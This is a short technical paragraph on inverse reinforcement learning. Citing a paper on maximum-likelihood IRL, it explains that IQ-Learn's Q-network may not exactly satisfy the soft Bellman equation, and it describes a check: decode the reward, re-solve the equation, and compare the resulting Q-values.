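*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* notes that IQ-Learn's network need not satisfy the soft Bellman equation exactly. If the problem is small enough, users of Q-function methods can also test for this by decoding the reward from the network, solving the equation with that reward, and comparing the resulting Q-values with the network's. A large gap means that the learned policy doesn't match the decoded reward.
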